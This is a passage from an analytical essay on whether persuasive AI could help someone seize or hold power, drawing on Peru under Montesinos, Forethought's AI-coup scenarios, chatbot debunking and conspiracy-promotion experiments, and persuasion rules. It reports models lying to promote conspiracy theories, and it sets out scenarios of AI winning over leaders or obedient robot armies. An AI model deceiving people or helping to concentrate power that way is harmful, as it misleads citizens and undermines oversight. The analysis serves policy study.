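*Winning coalitions.* Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists developed the idea of a winning coalition in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They also define a larger group, the selectorate, which contains everybody with some formal say in choosing the ruler. Suppose a ruler needs 1,000 supporters and could draw them from a selectorate of 100,000. A rival who took over would have the same choice. If he chose at random, each current supporter's chance of a place in his coalition would be:

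W ÷ S = 1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1%

Here W is the size of the winning coalition and S the size of the selectorate. A supporter who now gets $10,000 a month would be foolish to defect for a promise of $30,000 if the chance of receiving it is 1%, because the promise is then worth only $300 a month on average. If the ruler needed 50,000 supporters out of 100,000, the chance would be 50% and the same promise would be worth $15,000.

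When a ruler depends on few people, a challenger has fewer people to persuade, but each is harder to win over. The challenger has to convince them that he'll still need them once he has won, and they know he would say so whether or not it was true. Real challengers don't choose whom to keep at random, and those who join early may have better odds of being kept.

In Peru, perhaps only about 40 people really mattered: a dozen members of Congress, three judges, the television owners and the 17 top military commanders. Montesinos hardly needed to persuade the commanders, because he controlled promotions and 13 of the 17 had been his classmates as cadets.

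*Mass protest.* The 3.5% figure comes from Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, who studied campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence between 1900 and 2006. No campaign in the study failed when at least 3.5% of the population took part in its largest event. That share would have been about a million people in Peru in 2000 and would be nearly 12 million in the United States today.

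*Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) treats the 3.5% figure as a description of past movements, not a law. Bahrain's movement failed after 2011 even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak, and most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) adds Brunei as a second exception and reports that the success rate of civil resistance fell from 65% in the 1990s to below 34% after 2010. Chenoweth attributes much of this decline to security forces, which now defect less often because governments purge doubtful officers, train the rest to resist appeals from protesters, and sometimes bring in foreign troops.

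Chenoweth's wider claim, made with Maria Stephan, that nonviolent campaigns succeed much more often than violent ones is also in dispute. Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed their work in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* and found no clear basis for the claim.

An AI that got 3.5% of a country onto the streets might not get the usual result. Chenoweth warns, in remarks quoted by Commons Library, that nobody knows whether the rule will hold once people deliberately aim for the number. In the past, such a crowd usually meant that many more people supported the movement and that organisers had spent a long time preparing. If a chatbot could gather the crowd by prompting people who already agreed, much as chatbots did with petitions, its size would be weaker evidence of wide support or long preparation. Even a protest that removes a ruler doesn't decide who comes next,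 so the persuader would still need another way to take power.

### Rulers who manage information

Some rulers rely on persuasion more than Montesinos did. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) argues that many recent authoritarian leaders stay in power by convincing the public that they are competent and well-meaning, an impression that open violence would spoil. Informational autocrats only have to mislead people about how well they govern, whereas Hitler and Stalin tried to change what people valued. The paper's examples include Fujimori, Vladimir Putin and Hugo Chávez.

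Guriev and Treisman's data fit this account. Among dictators who lasted at least five years, 62% of those who took office in the 1980s had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took office in the 2000s. They accept that rising education and pressure from abroad could also explain much of the decline.

In Guriev and Treisman's theory, persuasion works on the general public but not on an informed elite, who can see that the ruler is incompetent, so the ruler has to buy the elite's silence or censor them. In surveys from authoritarian states, highly educated people do tend to be more critical of the government than others, the reverse of the pattern in democracies. *How Modern Dictators Survive*, a more mathematical version of the theory, finds that buying the elite's silence and censoring them both make propaganda more useful. It also finds that an incompetent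 ruler's reputation can improve while living standards fall, as long as economic shocks aren't too large.

A simple example shows how that could happen. Suppose a competent ruler faces a crisis too big to hide in 5% of years. An incompetent one, who hides his smaller failures, faces such a crisis in 20%. Citizens start out thinking there is an even chance that their ruler is competent. After five years without an obvious crisis, the odds that he is competent are:

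(0.95 ÷ 0.80)⁵ = 2.4 to 1

Citizens now put the probability at 70%, even though their lives may have been slowly getting worse. One obvious crisis would cut it to 37%. Most of the effect came from hiding the small failures, so the ruler's propaganda didn't have to be brilliant.

The Chinese government's online propaganda relies even less on argument. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, estimate that the government writes about 448 million social media posts a year while posing as ordinary citizens. They extracted more than 43,000 of these posts from the leaked emails of one district's propaganda office and found that almost none argued with critics, contrary to what many journalists and academics had assumed. Most were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and praise for revolutionary heroes. The posts tended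 to appear in coordinated bursts, which suggests that officials wanted to draw attention away from events that might lead to protests.

The national estimate depends on how typical that district was, and King and colleagues inferred the purpose from the pattern. If they are right, a government with enormous resources chose to change the subject rather than try to win the argument. Answering a complaint also tells more people about it. The government might choose differently if it had an AI that could reliably persuade people in private, where nobody else would see the complaint.

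### What decay means for holding power

The effects of persuasion fade, so a ruler who depends on it has to keep renewing it. Suppose 45% of citizens would support him anyway, he needs 50%, and everyone talks to a state chatbot once a month. As in the earlier example, each conversation adds 10 points, and 40% of the total gain remains by the next conversation. In the long run, his support swings between about 52% just before a conversation and 62% just after it. If the chatbot goes offline just after a conversation, his support falls to about 52% after one month and below 48% after two.

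On these assumptions, the ruler is secure only while he controls the channel. This is easier for an incumbent than for a challenger, because an incumbent can block rival channels. AI would also make the constant renewal less work. Montesinos had to meet with television owners daily, whereas a chatbot that people already use for other things could do the job unsupervised.

The decay of persuasion's effects matters much less if the ruler uses a brief period of support to change institutions. Fujimori was popular in 1992, when he closed Congress and suspended the constitution. Later laws let the government dismiss many judges at will, and by 1997 these "provisional" judges made up 73% of the judiciary. A judge appointed while the ruler is popular can still rule in his favour years after people stop believing him. Short-lived persuasion could therefore contribute to lasting entrenchment, but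 the entrenchment would come mostly from the laws and appointments.

### Replacing supporters with AI workers

All these routes assume that rulers need people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could end this dependence. Soldiers can refuse to fire and civil servants can refuse to cooperate, which limits even a dictator. If AI systems and robots did their jobs and obeyed one leader, that leader would have far fewer people to persuade. A general strike would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' work. After a successful coup, the leader could replace even his closest allies.

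Fewer people would need persuading because AI had taken over their work, not because it had become better at persuading them. Forethought lists persuasion among AI's dangerous capabilities, along with weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. But its scenarios require AI that outperforms top human experts in many fields, and in some cases robots that can fully replace soldiers. The report is therefore mainly a warning about very general AI, and a world that built only narrow systems would avoid the danger it describes. Because it relies on arguments and scenarios about systems that don't yet exist, it gives little idea of how likely such a coup is.

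Persuasion could still matter while the replacement was under way. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military hurriedly buys AI-controlled robots during a crisis, and the head of state presses for them to obey him. The robots are trained to follow both the law and his orders, but their training doesn't settle which comes first. A persuasive head of state might need to convince only a few officials to approve that design. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and that no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Both measures would increase the number of people who have to agree.

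### Would one leader be enough?

The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that an AI might need to win over only the head of an AI company or an ambitious politician. Montesinos came close to testing this. He reportedly called Fujimori "completely malleable". Within a year of the 1990 election, retired generals were telling US intelligence officers that the intelligence service was in effect running the state. But Montesinos had to pay opposition politicians, judges, television owners, at least six members of Fujimori's own party in Congress and three of Fujimori's ministers.

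Influence over Fujimori was still Montesinos's most valuable asset. It gave him control of military promotions and of a secret budget that grew more than fiftyfold in ten years, and both helped him control everyone else. But when the tape came out, Fujimori threatened to dismiss him, and Montesinos threatened to release more tapes in response. He evidently didn't trust persuasion alone to hold even Fujimori, whom he claimed to control.

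Company heads depend on other people too. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days because several hundred employees, most of the staff, threatened to leave. An AI that had won over only Altman would have lost its influence when the board acted.

How much a persuaded leader could deliver depends on what the persuader wants. People usually carry out routine orders without asking why, so the head of a social media company could probably get a weight in its ranking algorithm changed. An order to make the next AI model secretly loyal to him would be much harder to pass off as routine. The engineers who build and test the model would have to go along with it, unless AI systems that obeyed him had already replaced them.

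## Debunking chatbots, health advice and proposals to restrict AI persuasion

If persuasive AI could help someone take or keep power, one response would be to stop companies from building it. But the same systems can talk people out of false beliefs, and health services hope to use them to promote vaccines and cancer screening.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence of a benefit is in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. They rated their belief from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and only those above 50 continued. Some then talked for about eight minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to refute their evidence. A control group talked to the same model about something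 unrelated. The researchers told everyone that they were talking to an AI.

Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. In both, people lost about a fifth of their original belief. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Even people who believed that fraud had decided the 2020 US election moved by about 11 points. The effect was smallest among people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview, at 5.8 points with a margin of error almost as large.

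Many psychologists had argued that people believe conspiracy theories to satisfy needs, such as a sense of control, and that evidence would therefore not change their minds. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier debunkers had lacked the right evidence. Committed believers often know more details than the sceptics they argue with, and two people may believe the same theory for different reasons. A language model can draw on information about nearly all of those details and respond to the ones a particular person mentions. *Just the facts* describes a later experiment in which 1,297 people had one of eight versions of the conversation, and the effect persisted in most of them.

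When the researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, they found no detectable decline in the effect. But in the later *Science* experiments on policy issues, about 60% of the effect had gone after one month. Perhaps people remember a rebuttal of a specific piece of evidence whenever they think of that evidence, whereas their opinion about a tax depends on many considerations and on the week's news. This is only a guess, since the studies used different models, topics and participants.

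In 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern about the 2024 study's data. According to Phelan's summary, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and an error in their code had added spurious rows to the public dataset. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that Brendan Nyhan, who wasn't involved in the study, had reproduced its results with his students in two independent experiments. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data covering 748 people in the study's first experiment and 1,346 in its second. Belief still fell by about 20%, and the effect still lasted two months. The more detailed figures above come from the original analysis, so some may change slightly.

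Long-established theories are relatively easy to debunk because people have been rebutting them for decades. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the method on two recent events, the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, 1,514 Americans with conspiratorial beliefs about these events talked to a debunking chatbot, read a 15-item fact sheet, or discussed cats and dogs. The chatbot could counter the theories even though investigators still knew little. It also said when there wasn't enough information to draw a conclusion, which a propagandist would have no reason to make a chatbot do.

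### The same model arguing the other way

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a chatbot can promote conspiracy theories as well as it debunks them. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. The researchers allowed the models to lie in every experiment except the third.

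| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

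Both versions of GPT-4o that could lie were about as effective at promoting the theory as at debunking it. Removing the safeguards made little difference, because the standard model also promoted the theory in 97% of conversations. Claude told half as many falsehoods as Grok and was at least as persuasive, which fits the earlier finding that lying in itself doesn't make a model more persuasive. These experiments had no control group, but previous studies of this kind found almost no change among people who talked about something else.

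In the first experiment, participants rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger than the debunking chatbot's, said it gave them more new information, and trusted AI more afterward.

The results favour the truth in some ways. With the unguarded GPT-4o, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when it debunked their theory, and only 7% moved that far when it promoted one. A second conversation refuting the false claims also cut belief by 19.2 points, leaving people more sceptical than when they started. However, the researchers held it straight after the first conversation and told people that the AI had misled them, which a real propagandist wouldn't do.

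People were also more cautious in public. In the fourth experiment, they drafted a social media post about the theory and said how likely they were to share it. Debunking reduced the proportion who would have posted in favour of the theory by a net 24 percentage points. Promoting the theory raised that proportion by at most 9 points with any model, an increase that could be due to chance. Someone trying to create the appearance of a popular movement needs people to speak up, not just to believe in private.

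### What an instruction to be accurate changed

In the third experiment the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. As the table shows, this removed more than half of its power to promote conspiracy theories and little or none of its power to debunk them.

Part of the reduction came from the model changing sides. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it should have promoted a theory, it failed to do so, often because it began to list facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. If x is the average effect in the rest:

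(0.852 × x) + (0.148 × −14.4) = 4.6

This makes x about 8 points. Weaker persuasion therefore accounts for the drop from 11.9 to about 8 points, and changing sides accounts for the further drop to 4.6.

The remaining 8 points show that a model can mislead people with statements that are mostly true, a practice called paltering. For example, it could truthfully describe secret medical experiments that governments ran in the twentieth century and let the reader conclude that the trails behind aircraft are another secret experiment. A fact-checker who checked each claim in the conversation might find nothing to correct.

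Accuracy mattered a lot here, even though telling a model to make things up didn't help it persuade people about policy. The most likely reason for the difference is that both sides of a policy debate have plenty of accurate facts to use, whereas an automated fact-checker rated 91% of these conspiracy theories as false. A rule requiring accuracy would therefore hinder someone spreading a rumour much more than someone arguing for a political party.

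OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved as if it already had such a rule. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it complied in only 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the others. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, but the makers of the other three models hadn't done so.

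### Trials of health advice

Chatbots have done less well in trials of health campaigns, partly because these trials often compared them with another intervention rather than with none. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children hadn't been vaccinated, or weren't known to have been, against human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer. They randomly assigned the parents to spend at least three minutes reading official health information, to spend at least three minutes talking to GPT-4o, or to do neither.

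The official information raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations. A chatbot with GPT-4o's usual style raised it by 0.48, and one that gave short, chatty answers by 0.33. After 45 days, neither chatbot had a detectable effect, while the official information still had a modest one. None of the groups reported more vaccinations than the control group. In each chatbot group, more than 30 parents began the session but dropped out before rating their intentions, compared with nine in the group that read the official information.

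A trial on bowel cancer screening was a little more favourable. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025), 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened each read a text by medical experts, read a single message from GPT-4.1, talked to a chatbot, or read something irrelevant. Both AI versions raised the intention to take a stool test by about 13 points out of 100, compared with 7.5 for the experts' text. They did no better than the experts' text at encouraging colonoscopies. The researchers detected no advantage for the conversation over the single message, although people spent three minutes longer on it. It is not known how many participants later had a test.

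The most encouraging trial measured what people did. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, gave a chatbot to parents of girls in 90 Chinese school classes for two weeks, while parents in another 90 classes got only the usual local information. Of the 1,294 parents offered the chatbot, 7.1% had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of parents in the other classes. Most of these were bookings, and only 17 girls in the chatbot group had received the vaccine.

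The Chinese chatbot doesn't seem to have changed many minds. Parents' stated willingness to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, and the difference in vaccine confidence could easily be due to chance. But 49% of the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the other group. About three-quarters of parents were willing to vaccinate from the start, and many asked the chatbot practical questions about cost, age limits and where to book. The result resembles the petition experiments, in which chatbots got signatures mostly from people who already agreed. Because the trial had no group that received equally good written information, it can't show that a conversation was necessary.

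A fourth trial, reported in *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), gave 177 vaccine-hesitant adults in Hong Kong either five weeks of online lessons and chatbot conversations about COVID-19 vaccines or links to government websites. The lessons and chatbot did not reduce hesitancy, the main outcome, more than the links did. Trust in the government's vaccine information did rise, perhaps because one of the five lessons covered the government's efforts. The trial was small and measured several outcomes, so the rise may be due to chance. Still, a public health chatbot could plausibly win some goodwill for the government that runs it.

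These trials suggest that public health would lose less from a ban on persuasive chatbots than the chatbots' promoters imply, at least for now. Debunking would lose more, because a leaflet can't address each person's reasons for believing a false claim.

### Why the skill is hard to remove

The chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories and those that debunked them used the same models with different instructions. Both tasks required the model to find claims relevant to one person's reasons, state them clearly and answer objections. A developer could probably train a model to be worse at this, but it would then also be worse at explaining to a patient why a treatment is safe or to a tenant why a contract is risky.

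Refusals are more promising, because they leave the skill in place and limit when the model uses it. But they depend on the model detecting a bad purpose. That is easy when someone asks it to argue that the moon landing was fake, but harder when someone asks for help persuading a judge to retire early. The request could come from her family or from a ruler who wants to replace her, and the best arguments might be the same in both cases.

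Whoever controls a model's training can remove its refusals, as the researchers did with GPT-4o. OpenAI could do the same to GPT-5.2 if it wanted to use the model to promote a false story. People can also remove refusals from models they download, and cheap extra training can already make small downloadable models good at persuasion.

### The rules so far

OpenAI was the first big developer to set limits on persuasion, and later dropped them. Its original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models' persuasiveness on a four-level scale. The highest level, "critical", meant that a model could get almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. The level below, "high", meant roughly that it could sway a whole country as a leading campaigner might. OpenAI couldn't release a model that still rated "high" after safeguards. If those rules had still applied when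 AI beat champion debaters in 2026, the company would at least have had to discuss whether its models had reached that level.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biological and chemical dangers, hacking and AI that improves itself. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A peaceful takeover of a government might cause neither. In its announcement, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning or lobbying and investigating misuse.

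In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. Fortune (2025) reported a different complaint from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that the new version of the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (those given extra training). This matters because fine-tuning is one of the cheapest ways to make a model more persuasive.

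OpenAI has since brought the subject back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, alongside cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A European Union code of practice names the same four risks, so OpenAI probably included manipulation to comply with it.

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, likely causing severe harm. Persuading many people to rethink a tax would not meet this threshold, nor would any effect measured in the experiments so far.

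Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, dating from July 2025, which gives companies a recognised way to show that they are meeting the Act's duties. The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

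| Rule | Who checks, and how | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage rules | OpenAI, by investigating misuse of its products | Other companies' models, and anything OpenAI itself does |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Google DeepMind, by testing its models | Small effects on very many people |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | National authorities, usually after the fact | Harm that is hard to prove, and national security |
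| EU code of practice | The companies, in many cases with outside evaluators, reporting to the EU's AI Office | Smaller models, and companies that don't sign |

Article 5 would be hard to apply to the persuaders in the experiments. Someone who hears 37 claims in 14 minutes, most of them true, has arguably received more information than usual, even though they can't check it. A court would also have to decide whether voting for a different candidate counts as significant harm. The Act treats systems meant to influence votes as high-risk, which imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight but doesn't ban the systems.

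The code deals with manipulation in its safety and security chapter. That chapter misses small models because it applies only to those that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies a model's parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) it learned from, and then by six. For Llama 3.1 8B, the laptop-sized model from the *Science* experiments, that gives:

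6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

This is about a fourteenth of the limit. The model's extra training to persuade took far too little computing power to close the gap.

The harms covered by all these rules are hard to test for, because they are severe or significant and researchers can't ethically try to make people ruin their lives or support a coup. Researchers can measure opinions about rail fares or gifts of a few pence, then guess how the results would apply to a minister whose career is at stake. A company that wants to release its model has an incentive to underestimate the effect.

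### Restricting capability, use, reach or inaccuracy

A limit on capability would matter most if someone built a model far more persuasive than today's. Nothing measured so far comes close to OpenAI's old "critical" level, so a rule against releasing such a model would have almost no effect on companies now. It also wouldn't cover the moderately persuasive models that already exist. A threshold low enough to cover those would also cover the debunking chatbots.

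Rules on use avoid this problem because they can apply to some purposes and not others. A government can allow vaccine advice and forbid a chatbot from posing as someone's friend to win their support for a political cause. Such rules work best against parties, companies and ministries, which have money and reputations to lose. Covert operators won't obey them, and most conversations are private, so enforcement depends heavily on what the chatbot companies notice and choose to report.

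Limits on reach look more effective against mass persuasion. Halving a campaign's conversations halves its influence, and no official has to decide whether its messages are true. A law could cap automated political messages, or forbid a company with a dominant chatbot from favouring a party. These limits wouldn't help where power depends on a few people, since an adviser who talks to five generals needs only five conversations. Health campaigns would also need an exemption, which governments might apply too broadly.

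Requiring chatbots to be accurate protects most of the benefits of debunking, but the rule has gaps besides paltering. A model instructed to be accurate can still get facts wrong. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) reports a February 2025 test in which experts found problems in half of the answers from five chatbots. The answers were best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition. Newer models may well do better. Accuracy is even harder to ensure for political claims, because people disagree about what counts as accurate. A ruler who could define accuracy for every chatbot would also gain a powerful means of censorship. And the rule wouldn't stop propaganda that makes few factual claims, such as the patriotic slogans that Chinese officials post.

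Another option is to prepare people for AI persuasion instead of restricting it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, short warnings before a chat roughly halved its persuasive effect. The estimate hardly changed when the researchers excluded one group with a slightly too high dropout rate. Warnings don't require banning anything or judging which claims are true, but they may also weaken debunking if they make people resist AI arguments in general.

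Rules on use combined with limits on reach seem the best trade-off for today's persuasive AI systems. A capability threshold is worth having in case much stronger ones are developed.

### Who would hold a restricted persuader

A restriction rarely removes a technology altogether, so somebody has to decide who may still use it. In *Import AI 462*, Jack Clark warns that reserving AI persuasion for governments could concentrate power in them, and that authoritarian regimes might use it to stay in office. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells some of the models in question, but Peru's history supports his warning. A state-only licence would have given the technology to Montesinos but not to Channel N or the opposition politicians who released the tape. Nobody could then have used a rival system to counter the government as it renewed its fading influence.

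Clark also quotes Hackenburg and colleagues, who argue for wide access in their study of expert persuaders. They argue that cheap AI could help people who represent themselves in court, public defenders, small charities and local activists compete with opponents who can afford professionals.

The usual reply is that open access gives persuasive AI to everyone, including covert campaigns, fraudsters and foreign governments. It also doesn't make rivals equal. A charity and an oil company might use the same model, but only the oil company can pay to reach ten million people with it.

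The strength of this reply depends on how persuasive AI becomes. As long as a conversation shifts people's views by ten points and most of that fades, rival messages can offset much of the damage, and open access looks safer than a state monopoly. If a model could win almost anyone's lasting loyalty in an afternoon, rivals might not get a chance to answer, because whoever reached people first would keep them. Banning such a model for everyone, including the state, would then make sense, although the ban would be hard to verify.

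Article 5 of the EU's AI Act applies to public authorities as well as companies, but the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence chief who used a chatbot to win over judges might claim that exemption.

Governments could at least open their ordinary chatbots to inspection. A health ministry could publish its chatbot's instructions and every change to them, and let independent researchers question it regularly. That would make it easier to notice if a chatbot meant to give vaccine advice had also started to praise the president.
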